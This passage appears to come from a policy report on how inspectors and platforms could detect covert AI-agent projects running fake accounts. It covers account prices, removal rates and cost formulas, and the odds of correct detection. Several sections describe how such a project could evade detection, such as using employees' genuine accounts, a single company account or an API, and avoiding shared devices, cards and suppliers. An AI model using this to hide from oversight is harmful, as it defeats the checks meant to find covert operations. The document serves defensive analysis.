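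The average removal rate was 50.4%, the highest in the series, compared with 13% in 2024. This average gives the seven platforms equal weight, so if most of the 30,011 accounts were on Instagram and TikTok, the platforms together removed far fewer than half of them.

Facebook's success at detecting fake accounts depended heavily on the stage at which it checked them. It immediately suspended accounts that the researchers tried to register automatically, but it removed only 39% of the accounts that the sellers were using. The sellers' accounts had somehow already got through registration, and a buyer like IntelEye starts with accounts like these.

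The researchers registered accounts automatically on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube without using an AI agent. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the automated accounts immediately, though Bluesky had accepted accounts made by hand. The researchers couldn't automate registration on VKontakte, which allows it only through a phone app.

They also tested automatic posting. A language model wrote posts from stored prompts, other AI tools made the pictures and videos, and a commercial service published the results. After the initial set-up, this worked on every platform without human help. Because the steps were fixed, the test doesn't show that an agent could respond to a challenge or a suspicious user, though a network that only needs to publish doesn't require an agent.

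Five days after the researchers reported a sample of the surviving accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of the sample. X removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%, although these two had removed the most accounts on their own. Perhaps their systems had already caught the obvious fakes, and the remaining accounts still looked acceptable on a second inspection.

The purchases cost €252 and brought about 99,000 likes, comments, shares and views, or roughly four for a cent. This money only hired the accounts for a few clicks. The sellers kept them and could hire them out again, so the figure doesn't show what it costs to own a network. The report gives the same €252 total for a separate test with advertisements, but the two parts of that test add up to €251, so one of the totals may be a mistake.

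Meta said that its automated systems had removed most of IntelEye's accounts, but the StratCom Centre found that 61% of the purchased accounts on Facebook and 78% of those on Instagram were still there after five weeks. Both findings can be right, since IntelEye's accounts may have been online for longer, and 1,000 accounts arguing about one election could be easier to group.

Even the lower removal rates could overstate the share of covert agents' accounts that platforms would remove. Accounts that sell engagement serve many customers and leave a long trail of unrelated likes. The centre's researchers found them promoting cryptocurrency scams, Indian politicians and Chinese military parades. An account that an agent used twice a week to rent computing power would leave much less activity for a platform to detect.

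### What the known cases leave out

The public knows only about networks that someone detected and chose to report. Careless operators are easier to detect, so their networks are overrepresented. Suppose platforms find 80 of 100 careless networks and 5 of 100 careful ones, and report them all. Anyone who studied those 85 networks would conclude that operators of fake accounts are usually careless, because 80 of the 85 are, even though half of all the networks in this example are careful.

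Striking cases are more likely to be published. Anthropic says the cases in its report are the most notable and novel it has identified, not typical misuse. An unremarkable network of forty accounts that an agent runs competently might be left out even if Anthropic found it. The published cases may therefore exaggerate how ambitious operators are and understate how well they hide.

The known networks also had purposes that exposed them to people. An influence campaign has to reach an audience, a dating fraud has to take money from people who may complain, and Moltbook's agents were there for people to watch. A project that used accounts to collect data or rent servers would have no audience and perhaps no obvious victims, so the absence of such projects from the published cases is weak evidence that none exist.

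Searching more widely finds more fake accounts, but not all of them. For the StratCom Centre's report, the security company Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles that had discussed a Russian drone incursion into Poland, and classified 22% of them as fake. According to the report, newer fake accounts spend less time promoting one another and more time commenting under posts by journalists and influencers. Cyabra's analysts checked the findings by hand, but they could count only the fakes they recognised.

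Two independent searches would allow a rough estimate of how many networks both had missed. If a platform found 20 networks and an intelligence agency found 15, with 10 in common, the platform would have found two-thirds of the agency's networks. If it had also found two-thirds of all networks, there would be about 30 in total, and both searches would have missed 5. In practice the estimate would probably be too low, because a network that is easy for one searcher to find tends to be easy for the other. Meta also shares information with American law enforcement, so their discoveries aren't independent.

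Planting known accounts avoids this problem, and IntelEye came close to doing it. If Sellek's description is right, the company knows which accounts it bought, which ones its agents ran, and when each one stopped working. From those records, it could work out how many agent-run accounts survived on each platform and whether they lasted longer than the roughly 9,000 accounts the agents never used. Sellek said the purpose was to improve detection, and publishing those figures would help with that.

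## What a network of accounts costs to build and keep

According to IntelEye's co-founder, the company bought about 10,000 accounts and its agents ran about 1,000 of them. If so, each account in use cost about ten times the purchase price. Every operator pays for some accounts that fail as well as the ones that work, so estimating the cost of a network requires knowing how many attempts succeed and how long the accounts last, as well as the price of a code or a document.

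### A formula for one usable account

The cost of one usable account is roughly

(v/q + d + n + i + w) / s

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | Price of one attempt at phone verification |
| q | Share of attempts that succeed |
| d | The account's share of the cost of a device |
| n | Network access, such as a residential proxy |
| i | Identity material, such as a document or a synthetic identity |
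| w | Labour and the use of AI models |
| s | Survival rate, the share of accounts still usable after a stated period |

The formula divides v by q because sellers are assumed to charge for failed attempts. If a seller refunds failures, v alone is enough. Dividing by s spreads the cost of lost accounts over the accounts that survive. This overstates the cost if the operator can reuse a phone after losing the account on it.

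A US phone verification costs $0.26 on average in the Cambridge index. If half the accounts survive, phone verification costs about $0.58 per surviving account when 90% of attempts succeed and $2.48 when 21% succeed. Giving every account a $200 synthetic identity adds $400 per surviving account. For 1,000 surviving accounts, the phone checks would cost roughly $580 or $2,480, and the identities would cost $400,000.

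The two success rates come from a single test on American Facebook accounts, while the $0.26 is an average over hundreds of platforms. The $200 is a reported low price for an identity. If only one in four such identities passed a check, the identity cost would be $1,600 per surviving account.

### How long bought accounts last

A removal rate of one half is close to the best recent average, which comes from a test by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues in which platforms removed 50.4% of fake accounts within five weeks. The researchers also surveyed the price of a plain fake account on three markets in 2025. Dividing each price by the survival rate gives a cost per surviving account that differs greatly between platforms.

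| Platform | Price of an account (euro cents) | Still there after five weeks | Price per surviving account (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 78% | 1 |
| X | 1.3 | 18% | 7 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 96% | 8 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 61% | 14 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 45% | 15 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 45% | 26 |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 4% | About 1,800 |

The prices and survival rates may describe different accounts, because the researchers measured survival on accounts that had delivered fake likes and comments. Still, removals would raise the cost of a VKontakte account from 72 cents to €18.

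An Instagram account sells for less than a tenth of the Cambridge index's average price for an Instagram phone verification, and an X account for about 15% of the average price for X. The sellers can't be paying those prices for a new number each time. They may own their SIM cards, reuse numbers, or be selling off accounts that have already earned back their cost. So the formula probably overstates the cost of crude accounts bought in bulk.

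Accounts with an established audience have a different pattern of survival. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) checked 11,457 accounts that public marketplaces had advertised between February and June 2024, and found about 20% inactive. The share was 48% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram, but only 6% on Facebook and 5% on YouTube. That nearly reverses the order in the table, where TikTok removed hardly anything. The inactive accounts include some that their owners had deleted or renamed, and the median account in the study had 7,830 followers, so a survival rate measured on one kind of account may be quite wrong for another.

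Platforms tend to remove spam accounts early. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2018) followed accounts that spread phone numbers for scams and other spam. About 35% of the suspended accounts were removed within a day of their first post. Suspended accounts were active for 33 days on average and 158 days at most. The data are old, but they suggest why an account that survives its first month is worth more than a new one.

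An operator has to replace lost accounts to keep a network running. If half the accounts disappeared every five weeks, keeping 1,000 in service would take about 5,200 replacements a year. Phone verification at 29 cents each would cost about $1,500, and identities at $200 each would cost just over $1 million. The actual figures should be lower, because long-lived accounts would accumulate and the loss rate would fall.

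### What aged and verified accounts sell for

An operator can also buy accounts that have already passed the checks. In *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026), the internet security company DomainTools surveyed sellers' advertisements. One shop asked $9 for a new X account and $20 for an old one. Another offered accounts at a large cloud provider for $30, $45 or $70, apparently depending on how much computing each account may use. A third shop's listings included accounts for chatbots and AI coding tools. The survey doesn't report any test purchases, so some of these offers may be scams.

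Identity-verified accounts cost more where the identity check is strict, up to £2,000 for a British business bank account. But DomainTools also found a Chinese-language shop that listed TikTok accounts, some of them registered under real names, for only about $3.20. That price may have been for a more basic type of account, or the identity check may be much weaker than a bank's.

The median asking prices that Beluri and colleagues collected were $14 for a Facebook account, $17 for X, $298 for Instagram, $755 for TikTok and $759 for YouTube. X accounts have therefore been offered for between about a cent and $20, excluding those with large audiences. The cheapest may be gone within weeks. Buyers at the upper end pay for age and followers, which a covert agent project may not need.

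The average asking price can also be far above the average sale price. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) counted 25,404 accounts listed on one marketplace for a total of $366.7 million, or about $14,400 each. The 1,590 sales with a disclosed price totaled $1.16 million, or about $730 each. Cheaper accounts probably sell more often, so the gap doesn't mean that sellers accept a twentieth of what they ask.

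Some evidence suggests that age protects an account from suspension. *Unveiling the Risks of NFT Promotion Scams* (2023) examined Twitter accounts that promoted digital collectibles, many of them fraudulent. Twitter suspended 46% of the promoters during the study. The suspended accounts had a median age of 191 days, compared with 478 days for those that remained. Twitter may have been more lenient with older accounts, or their operators may simply have been better at avoiding suspension.

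DomainTools considers the sale of old accounts with a high reputation to be near-certain evidence of theft. That seems too strong, since the University of Cambridge describes small vendors who create and "farm" accounts by hand. Many of these accounts are probably stolen, though, and their real owners may complain. The platform may also notice if an account's device, country and recovery email all change at once. A bought account therefore may not last as long for its new operator as it did for the old one.

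### Phones, connections and model time

Few figures have been published for the other three terms, so the ones below are assumptions, chosen to show the terms' relative sizes over three months of use.

The device cost per account, d, depends mostly on whether the platform requires attestation. If it doesn't, one computer can serve many accounts and d is close to zero. If it does, and it allows three accounts per phone and a used phone costs $60, d is $20 before power and space. We assume $5 per account for network access. Residential proxy companies usually charge by data use, so an account that watches videos would cost more than one that only posts text.

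The fake dating personas that Anthropic found each sent about 36 messages a day. If a model processes 2,000 tokens per message at $1 per million tokens, a persona costs about 7 cents a day, or $6.50 over three months. An agent that operates a browser has to read whole pages, and at a million tokens a day it would cost $90 over the same period. Pictures add little to the cost, because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 buys thousands of AI-generated images or hundreds of videos.

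| Item | Cost of one account over three months |
|---|---|
| Phone verification, 90% success | $0.29 |
| Device | $20.00 |
| Network access | $5.00 |
| Model use, messages only | $6.50 |
| Total | $31.79 |
| Total per surviving account, if half survive | $63.58 |
| The same with a $200 synthetic identity | $463.58 |

A thousand surviving accounts would cost about $64,000 without identities and $464,000 with them. The verification code is less than 1% of the $31.79, so where a platform requires a real phone, even a tenfold rise in SIM prices would add only about $5 to the cost of a surviving account. Attestation would raise the cost much more, provided the platform can recognise a phone it has seen before.

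### Which costs AI reduces

A person who spent a minute on each of those 36 daily messages and earned $3 an hour would cost $162 over three months, compared with $6.50 for the model. Without an identity check, using the model instead of a person would cut the total cost per surviving account from about $375 to $64. If each account also needed a $200 identity, the total would fall from $775 to $464, or only 40%. A project that uses its accounts to rent servers would save even less, because those accounts write very little.

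AI may save operators more by helping accounts survive. An agent can vary its behaviour, answer a suspicious user, and change its approach when a platform starts removing accounts. If this raised the survival rate from 50% to 80%, a $200 identity would cost $250 per surviving account instead of $400. That $150 saving is more than the total cost of using the model for messages, and it comes from wasting fewer phones and identities, which AI can't make. No published study has measured whether agents keep accounts alive longer.

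Operators still have to obtain SIM cards and phones. AI can produce an image of a document or a face very cheaply, but the official record behind it costs as much as before, and so does hiring a live person for a video call. The dating studio hired one worker for every three personas. At an assumed wage of $150 a month, that would add $150 to the cost of each persona over three months, far more than the model would cost. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) also notes that scammers have trouble expanding their online infrastructure because established platforms have long experience of detecting scripts.

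### The price of waiting

An operator can age its own accounts instead of buying old ones, but it will lose some of them. If 5% disappear each month, 54% are left after a year. A new X account that cost $9 would have to sell for about $16.70 to cover those losses, before any upkeep. One shop asks $20 for an old account, which is slightly more, but it doesn't say how old its accounts are.

Fraudsters also lose income while they build synthetic identities. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Synthetic Identity Fraud Risk* points out that the return on an identity has to justify the months spent building it. The company sells fraud detection, but its reasoning is sound. Money tied up in 1,000 unfinished identities isn't earning anything, and the whole investment may fail when the operator tries to borrow.

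A covert project doesn't need a payout, so it can wait more easily for accounts to age if it plans ahead. Delay would be a problem if it needed accounts suddenly, for example after a provider closed the ones it had. Money can't make a new account older, and buying aged accounts brings back the risks that the history is stolen and that the seller knows something about the buyer. DomainTools advises companies to watch for accounts that do nothing for a long time and then suddenly send bulk requests to a service. Reserve accounts activated in a hurry might show this pattern.

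### When one link exposes the whole network

Dividing by the survival rate gives the right average cost even when accounts disappear together, but it leaves out the risk of ending up with too few. An operator might want a 95% chance of having 1,000 usable accounts in five weeks, when each account has a 50% chance of surviving that long. If the platform finds accounts independently of one another, the operator needs to start with about 2,075, which cost $415,000 at $200 each.

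If all the accounts share a payment card, and the platform either notices it and removes them all or misses it and removes none, each account still has a 50% chance of surviving. But an operator with 2,075 accounts has only a 50% chance of keeping any. To raise that chance above 95%, the operator would need five networks of 1,000 accounts that share nothing with one another, which would cost $1 million.

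Platforms try to remove connected accounts together. Meta says on its *Security* page that it takes down each adversarial network as a whole instead of removing accounts piecemeal. An investigator who finds one account therefore looks for everything connected to it before removing any of them, so the operator may not get an early warning from losing a few accounts first.

Sharing equipment saves an operator money but makes this outcome more likely. The gift-card network in Meta's report must have spent little on hardware because it ran so many accounts from a few devices, but those devices also linked the accounts to each other. Registration signals also linked the 575,000 idle accounts from Pakistan, which were worth about €49,000 at the market price of a Facebook account.

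A shared supplier can have the same effect. Meta observes that scammers increasingly divide the work, with one group making accounts and another using them, and that each handover gives investigators something to target. If all of a supplier's accounts share a flaw, its customers may all lose them in the same week, even if they don't know one another.

Outsiders can see very few of these links. When Beluri and colleagues compared names, descriptions and contact details, fewer than 5% of the advertised accounts matched another, and the largest group had 46 accounts. Platforms also hold device and payment records, so they may be able to link many of the rest.

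Having many accounts removed together sets an operator back more when the accounts are aged. An operator with enough money could replace 1,000 new accounts within days, but replacing 1,000 accounts it has kept for a year takes another year or a seller with a similar stock.

### What different operators can afford

Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced payments for Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues and found that one seller of fake engagement had received about $265,000 between September 2023 and October 2025, or roughly $10,200 a month. Another had received about $124,000. Both figures are minimums, because a seller can use many cryptocurrency addresses. A thousand phone-verified accounts would cost $580, which is less than two days' receipts for the larger seller. A thousand accounts on real phones would cost about six months' receipts, or almost four years' receipts with synthetic identities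 added.

Companies can spend much more. The *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, an unofficial compilation of Meta's reports, lists about $3.6 million in advertising for an influence operation that Meta removed in 2020 and attributed to an American public relations firm. Researchers claim that the online retailer Temu spent up to $962 million on advertisements that helped finance fake creators on Meta's platforms (Edwards 2026, *Temu spent up to $962 million on ads*). Both sums were for advertising, not accounts, but $464,000 is 13% of the first and about 0.05% of the second.

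A state may face quite different costs. It can issue genuine passports in invented names, which its own records would then confirm, and it can order a national carrier to supply SIM cards. Identity material, the main cost for everyone else, could then cost the state almost nothing, at least on services that accept that country's documents.

### Whether higher prices deter

The Cambridge team argues that SIM regulation could discourage online manipulation, and Anton Dek told the University of Cambridge that high prices for fake accounts are "likely to suppress rates of malicious online activity". This argument is convincing when applied to sellers of engagement. Buyers paid roughly a cent for four likes, comments, shares or views, so an account that costs $0.58 has to deliver about 200 of them to recover its cost. An account that costs $464 would have to deliver around 150,000. Few accounts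 would last that long, so an identity check strict enough to raise the cost to $464 would probably end the business on any platform that used it.

The argument is weaker for fraud with large payouts. CybelAngel's *A 101 Guide to Synthetic Identity Theft* gives $15,000 as the average loan a fraudster obtains before abandoning the identity, but it doesn't identify a source. If that figure is right, identities that cost $464 each would break even if one in 32 obtained a loan. A $200 package with no credit history might succeed much less often. The months of preparation and the chance of rejection probably deter more of this fraud than the purchase price does.

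A covert agent project doesn't have to recover its costs from the accounts. If it spends $100 million a year on computing and staff, a thousand accounts with identities and phones would add less than 0.5%. They would take up a tenth of the budget only if each usable account cost $10,000, over twenty times as much as in the example. A project that needed only 50 accounts would pay about $23,000 at the example's price. Even at Japan's average of $4.93 per verification, the phone checks for a thousand surviving accounts would cost only about $11,000.

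Well-funded operators seem to carry on despite losing accounts. Meta first reported on Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign, in 2022, and has been removing its accounts and advertisements ever since. In 2026 the campaign suddenly stopped on Meta's services, then returned a month later with the same high-volume methods, while the people behind it also started several smaller campaigns with different tactics. Meta concludes that disruption raises its adversaries' costs but doesn't necessarily end the threat. Doppelganger can start again in public with new accounts, but a covert project that loses a year-old cloud account may also lose the work stored in it, which would favour the platform.

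So any price that platforms are likely to impose probably wouldn't deter a funded project as it would low-margin fraud. Price could still matter to an agent acting without a sponsor, which would have to find a source for the first $464. It could also matter to a small team hiding its work from its own employer, because even if the employer could easily afford $464,000, the team would have to explain the payments to the accounts department.

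## What a flagged network says about who runs it

Almost anyone can afford a network of accounts that need only a phone check, so when a platform finds forty accounts with one operator, it could be a fraud ring, an advertising agency or, much less often, a covert agent project. To conclude that it is the last of these, an inspector would also need evidence that an AI agent decides what the accounts do and that the organisation behind the agent should have declared it.

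### From a shared operator to a covert project

Platforms can classify accounts as a network without knowing whether AI runs them. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records the tests that TikTok and Meta described to British MPs in March. Ali Law of TikTok said accounts count as a covert influence operation if they work together or share an operator, mislead users or the platform's systems, and try to manipulate public debate. David Agranovich said Meta looks for accounts that act as a network and use false identities to mislead people about who is behind them. Accounts run by either human employees or AI agents could meet both tests.

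A covert agent project that used TikTok accounts only to collect videos wouldn't be trying to manipulate public debate. TikTok might still remove the accounts as fakes, but they wouldn't belong in its monthly reports on covert influence networks. An inspector who relied on those reports could miss the project even if TikTok had removed its accounts.

Even if investigators proved that an AI agent runs the accounts, several kinds of operator could be behind it. Among the networks found so far, an app studio used AI to run fake dating profiles, and IntelEye called its political accounts an experiment. Whether either would count as a covert agent project depends on what the law requires organisations to declare. If the law covered only developing general-purpose agents, probably neither would count, because the studio rented its models and IntelEye used one that anyone can download.

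The people running the accounts may also be working for someone else. Meta traced a network of pro-Russian pages in France and Spain to foreign freelancers, who it thinks were probably hired to hide Russian clients' involvement. If a covert project hired freelancers this way, an inspector could identify all of them without learning who their client was.

### Ordinary explanations for linked accounts

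| Operator | Why the accounts look connected | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud ring | Shared devices, scripts and suppliers | A way for victims to pay |
| Marketing firm | One office manages many clients' accounts | Contracts with named clients |
| Influence operation | The accounts promote the same causes | A political message aimed at an audience |
| Researchers | The accounts follow an experimental schedule | A study plan or a published result |
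| Household | A family shares a tablet and a home connection | A few accounts with long, separate histories |
| People with declared personal agents | Many agents run on the same cloud computers | An established customer behind each agent |

A flagged network may be committing fraud even when inspectors see no payments and no complaints from victims. Meta removed about 5,000 Instagram accounts, run mainly from Uganda, that posed as charities and animal rescuers. The accounts posted distressing videos, and each profile linked to an outside donation page. Donors expected nothing in return, so many never realised they had been cheated.

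Researchers can look like customers of fraudsters. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought likes and comments to test the platforms, and their purchases were the same as those of someone who wanted to look popular.

Declared personal agents are likely to cause more false positives as people start to use them. In ASIS International's *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI*, Frank Teruel of Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, says the company's research found that legitimate and malicious agents had identical technical characteristics. He warns that blocking all automation would turn away real customers. He gives no data, and his company sells protection against this kind of fraud. Still, the claim fits the fingerprint studies, which could often identify an agent's software but not its user's purpose.

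Suppose a cloud service has a million customers, and 2% of them let a declared agent manage their account. That makes 20,000 legitimate agent-run accounts. If a covert project runs 200 more, a perfect detector of AI agents would flag all 20,200, and only about 1% of the flagged accounts would belong to the project.

Teruel recommends "Know Your Agent" checks, which link each agent to a verified user's account and monitor for later changes. These checks could clear many legitimate agents, but they would also clear a covert project's agents if the project had bought verified accounts.

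### How many fake accounts platforms remove

Platforms remove so many fake accounts that removing a covert project's accounts would not visibly change the totals. Meta (2026) told another committee of MPs in May that it had acted on about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025. The trade body VAB calculated from Meta's data that the total for the year was 3.5 billion (PPC Land, *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds*).

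The quarterly TikTok figures below come from Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026) and Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan*. The LinkedIn total comes from Fraud Blocker, another company that sells fraud protection, which published a copy of LinkedIn's own table. The X figure comes from *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing* (Fernández, 2026), a letter from X's head of government affairs for the Americas.

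| Service | Period | Fake accounts stopped or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | October to December 2024 | 1.4 billion |
| Facebook | April to June 2025 | 687 million |
| Facebook | July to September 2025 | 692 million |
| Facebook | October to December 2025 | 1.1 billion |
| X | October 2024 to September 2025 | 282.6 million |
| TikTok | October to December 2025 | 147.7 million |
| TikTok | January to March 2026 | 86.3 million |
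| LinkedIn | January to June 2025 | 83.8 million |

The totals aren't directly comparable, because X's figure covers only suspensions for "Multiple Accounts and Coordination" and LinkedIn's includes accounts stopped at registration. They are also a poor guide to how many fakes are active. In a report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) estimated that fakes made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth, while removals rose by 59%.

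X's figures for suspended accounts are hard to reconcile. *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* (Cluley, 2026) reports that X told MPs it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for manipulation and spam. But the figures in the April letter for the two years from October 2023 to September 2025 add up to only 748.5 million. X renamed its categories between those years and may have narrowed them, so both statements could be right, but we can't infer a trend from them.

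LinkedIn's total was about five times as high as in the second half of 2021, but the company stopped 73% of the fakes at registration, almost the same share as before. Social Media Today reports that LinkedIn's detections of inauthentic activity in the EU rose by 46% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The increase could mean more AI-generated activity, but LinkedIn has also been working harder to find it.

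The six influence networks in Meta's first threat report of 2026 contained about 1,450 Facebook accounts, or just over one for every million fake accounts Meta acted on in the last quarter of 2025.

Some removals are mistakes. Meta estimates that its enforcement precision in the first half of 2026 was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which presumably means that about nine in 100 actions on Facebook were wrong. This can be consistent with Meta's earlier claim that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content, because that was a share of everything users posted. The precision figures cover all of Meta's rules. The error rate for fake accounts alone is probably much lower, since many were obviously created by a script. Meta says its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation, will examine how it disables accounts for the first time.

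### Why most positive results would be wrong

Suppose one in 10,000 flagged networks belongs to a covert agent project. This figure is only an example, because nobody knows the real share. Suppose also that an inspector has a further test that catches 90% of these projects and wrongly marks 1% of all other networks.

Out of a million flagged networks, 100 would belong to covert projects, and the test would mark 90 of them. It would also mark 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 networks. Of the 10,089 marked networks, 90, or about 0.9%, would belong to covert projects.

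Calculating with odds gives the same result. The test is 90 times as likely to flag a covert project's network as to flag any other network, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 90. This raises them from 1:9,999 to about 1:111, which still leaves the suspicion very weak.

A second test with the same error rates, and mistakes unrelated to those of the first, would help a great deal.

| Positive results required | Covert projects still marked | Other networks still marked | Chance that a marked network belongs to a covert project |
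|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 99% |

Each extra test also misses some real projects, so by the third the inspector would have lost 27 of the 100.

Having independent tests matters more than having many. Suppose the first test looks for networks with no visible income and the second for large computing bills. A university laboratory could trigger both. If the second test wrongly flagged one in five of the networks the first had wrongly flagged, instead of one in a hundred, about 2,000 innocent networks would remain along with the 81 projects, and only 3.9% of double positives would be correct.

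Nobody could measure the 90% today, because that would take a collection of known covert projects. Measuring the 1% would be easier but would still take many ordinary networks, since a test that made no mistakes on 300 of them could still have a true error rate of nearly 1%.

The same test is much more useful when other evidence has raised a suspicion. If an informant's report made it 5% likely that a particular network belonged to a covert project, a positive result would raise that to 83%. Account records are therefore better suited to checking a lead than to searching everyone's accounts for one.

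### Projects that need few accounts

A covert project may not need Sybil accounts. It could open one account in the name of an ordinary company and pay for whatever it needs. The cloud provider would see a real business with a valid payment card. The company might misdescribe its work, but checks for false identities wouldn't reveal that.

It could also use its employees' accounts. If 200 staff each have a genuine account, opened years ago on their own phone, the project has 200 identities that should pass every check in use. But the employees would know about the arrangement, and any of them might report it.

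A project needs even fewer accounts if it uses an API, which lets a program request data from a service directly instead of opening pages in a browser. Fernández says X charges API customers by use and sets no monthly caps, so a project could read a large volume of public posts through a single paid account. Posting is more restricted. Fernández told the Foreign Affairs Committee that X had recently limited automated replies to cases where someone mentions the replying account. A project that argues with strangers would therefore have more reason to use false accounts than one that only collects data.

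Compromised accounts are another option, but their owners may notice and complain. Using them also adds a crime that could expose the project, so a patient organisation would probably avoid them.

### When nobody has flagged anything

These alternatives affect how much an inspector can infer when platforms report no suspicious network. Suppose half of all covert projects use no Sybil accounts, and platforms flag one in five of the rest. Platforms would then miss 90% of covert projects.

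If an inspector begins with a 5% suspicion that an organisation has a covert project, finding no flag lowers it only slightly:

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5%

The 1 in the formula assumes that platforms never flag an organisation that has no project. If they wrongly flagged 10% of such organisations, silence would be equally likely whether or not an organisation had a project, and the suspicion would stay at 5%.

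Asking more platforms would help if each had an independent chance of detecting the project. If five platforms each had a 10% chance of flagging it and no false positives, and none of them flagged it, the suspicion would fall to about 3%. In practice it would probably fall less, because a project that works through its employees' real accounts would go undetected on all five for the same reason.

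If platforms reported nothing, that would be strong evidence against a covert agent project only if they could detect most such projects. With a 90% chance of detection, the lack of a report would lower the same 5% suspicion to about 0.5%. No published test comes close to showing that platforms detect covert agent projects at that rate.

### Evidence that could separate the cases

If the odds that a flagged network is a covert project start at one in 10,000, evidence would have to be about 10,000 times as common among covert projects as among other flagged networks to make a covert project more likely than not. Three independent clues would be enough if each were about 22 times as common among covert projects. The table lists some candidate clues and what is known about whether they work.

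| Evidence | Innocent or rival explanation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No visible way of earning money | Research, a hobby, or accounts waiting for a buyer | Conjectural |
| One objective pursued across unrelated services | A company that uses several suppliers | Tested on scams and propaganda, conjectural for agent projects |
| Links to large computing purchases | A university, a film studio or a declared AI company | Conjectural |
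| Accounts that all stop when a connection or provider fails | Unrelated customers of that provider | Observed in an influence operation, conjectural for agent projects |

A lack of visible income would have been misleading in at least one large case. The 575,000 idle accounts from Pakistan had no visible income, but Meta thinks their operators were ageing them for later scams. Teruel suggests looking for operators who seem not to care about cost, for example because they keep trying despite a very low success rate. A well-funded covert project might behave this way, but he reports no results from this approach.

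Companies have connected accounts on different services by identifying a shared objective. Meta has published more than 6,000 web domains and other indicators, including accounts on X, for the Russian influence campaign Doppelganger. Companies could match those accounts because they spread the same propaganda in public. A covert project's accounts might never post anything that outsiders could compare.

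Large computing purchases seem more specific to AI development, and accounts linked to them would deserve a closer look. But many organisations buy computing for other reasons, and declared AI companies buy the most, so a purchase would be informative mainly if the buyer had no plausible use for it. Request metadata can link accounts to a named organisation more directly, as Anthropic says it did with Moonshot in the distillation case.

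In the clearest example of accounts stopping together, 1,300 X accounts posing as Scottish nationalists went silent when Iran shut down its internet, according to Emily Thornberry, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee. Fernández said that X had acted on some accounts that matched the public reporting. The timing suggests that the accounts were run from Iran, but it doesn't show which organisation ran them or whether AI was involved.

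### What platforms lose when they act early

A platform that blocks an account at sign-up protects its users but never learns what the account was for. It may still keep a phone number, an address and a device fingerprint, which can help it find other accounts with the same operator.

Agranovich gave MPs an example of what waiting can reveal. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, accounts that had been mostly inactive, many of them in Romania and Moldova, began posting about the war within about a week. If Meta had removed them earlier as idle fakes, it might never have connected them with the war. But leaving suspicious accounts up to study them gives their operators time to do harm. Agranovich said Meta usually takes hours or days to identify and remove an influence network, and at most weeks.

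Evidence is also lost when services delete records quickly. Agranovich said Meta preserves information about covert influence operations in case the police ask for it. Information about an account that an automatic filter blocks as ordinary spam is presumably less likely to be preserved. If a service deletes sign-up records after 90 days, and a project opens 600 accounts at a steady rate over a year, an inspector at the end of the year would find records for about 148 of them.

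Even complete records may show only part of a project. Meta found a network of more than 2,000 accounts, mainly from Ghana and Nigeria, after the National Elder Fraud Coordination Center sent it email addresses linked to fraud. The scammers used the accounts on Meta's services mostly for preparation, then moved their targets to other sites. Without the email addresses, the activity on Facebook and Instagram might not have looked serious enough to investigate.

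### Sharing indicators between companies

Companies already have channels for exchanging such leads. Meta's Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange (FIRE) shares information with other companies through the ThreatExchange platform, and with companies and governments through the Global Signal Exchange. Meta says it has more than 95 partners across these channels, and that the exchanges have led directly to the removal of hundreds of thousands of accounts, web addresses and other material.

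One investigation started with a few advertising accounts that a FIRE partner had reported. Meta found more than 10,000 connected accounts and other assets, which it says were part of a scam aimed at older Americans. It blocked the scam's web domains and shared them with its partners so the partners could block them too.

Companies can also act together against different parts of an operation. During a joint effort against scam centres in May 2026, Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups. Coinbase froze over $3 million in cryptocurrency, Microsoft suspended roughly 20,000 accounts, and SpaceX cut off thousands of satellite internet kits. Thai police arrested 63 people. An inspector pursuing a covert agent project would need a similar range of partners, particularly cloud providers and banks.

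Companies mostly use these exchanges to share indicators of things they have already judged harmful, such as scam websites. A covert project with forty cloud accounts that do nothing visibly harmful might never produce such an indicator. To find it, companies would have to compare phone numbers, payment cards and devices belonging to customers who have done nothing obviously wrong.

Comparing every user's phone number across companies would seriously intrude on people's privacy. It could reveal that someone has accounts with a dating site, a mental-health service and a political forum, which they may have deliberately kept separate. Scrambling the numbers before exchanging them would offer little protection, because a computer can scramble every possible number and look for matches. If one company wrongly flagged a number and the others trusted that flag, the number's owner could also lose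 access to many services at once and might not know where to appeal.

A narrower search would begin with one suspected organisation. With a court's permission, an inspector could send each service a list of that organisation's known payment cards, phone numbers and devices, and receive only the matching accounts. This would expose far fewer people than a general search and start from a stronger suspicion. But it would miss accounts linked only to identifiers the inspector didn't know about, and it would depend on services still having the records.
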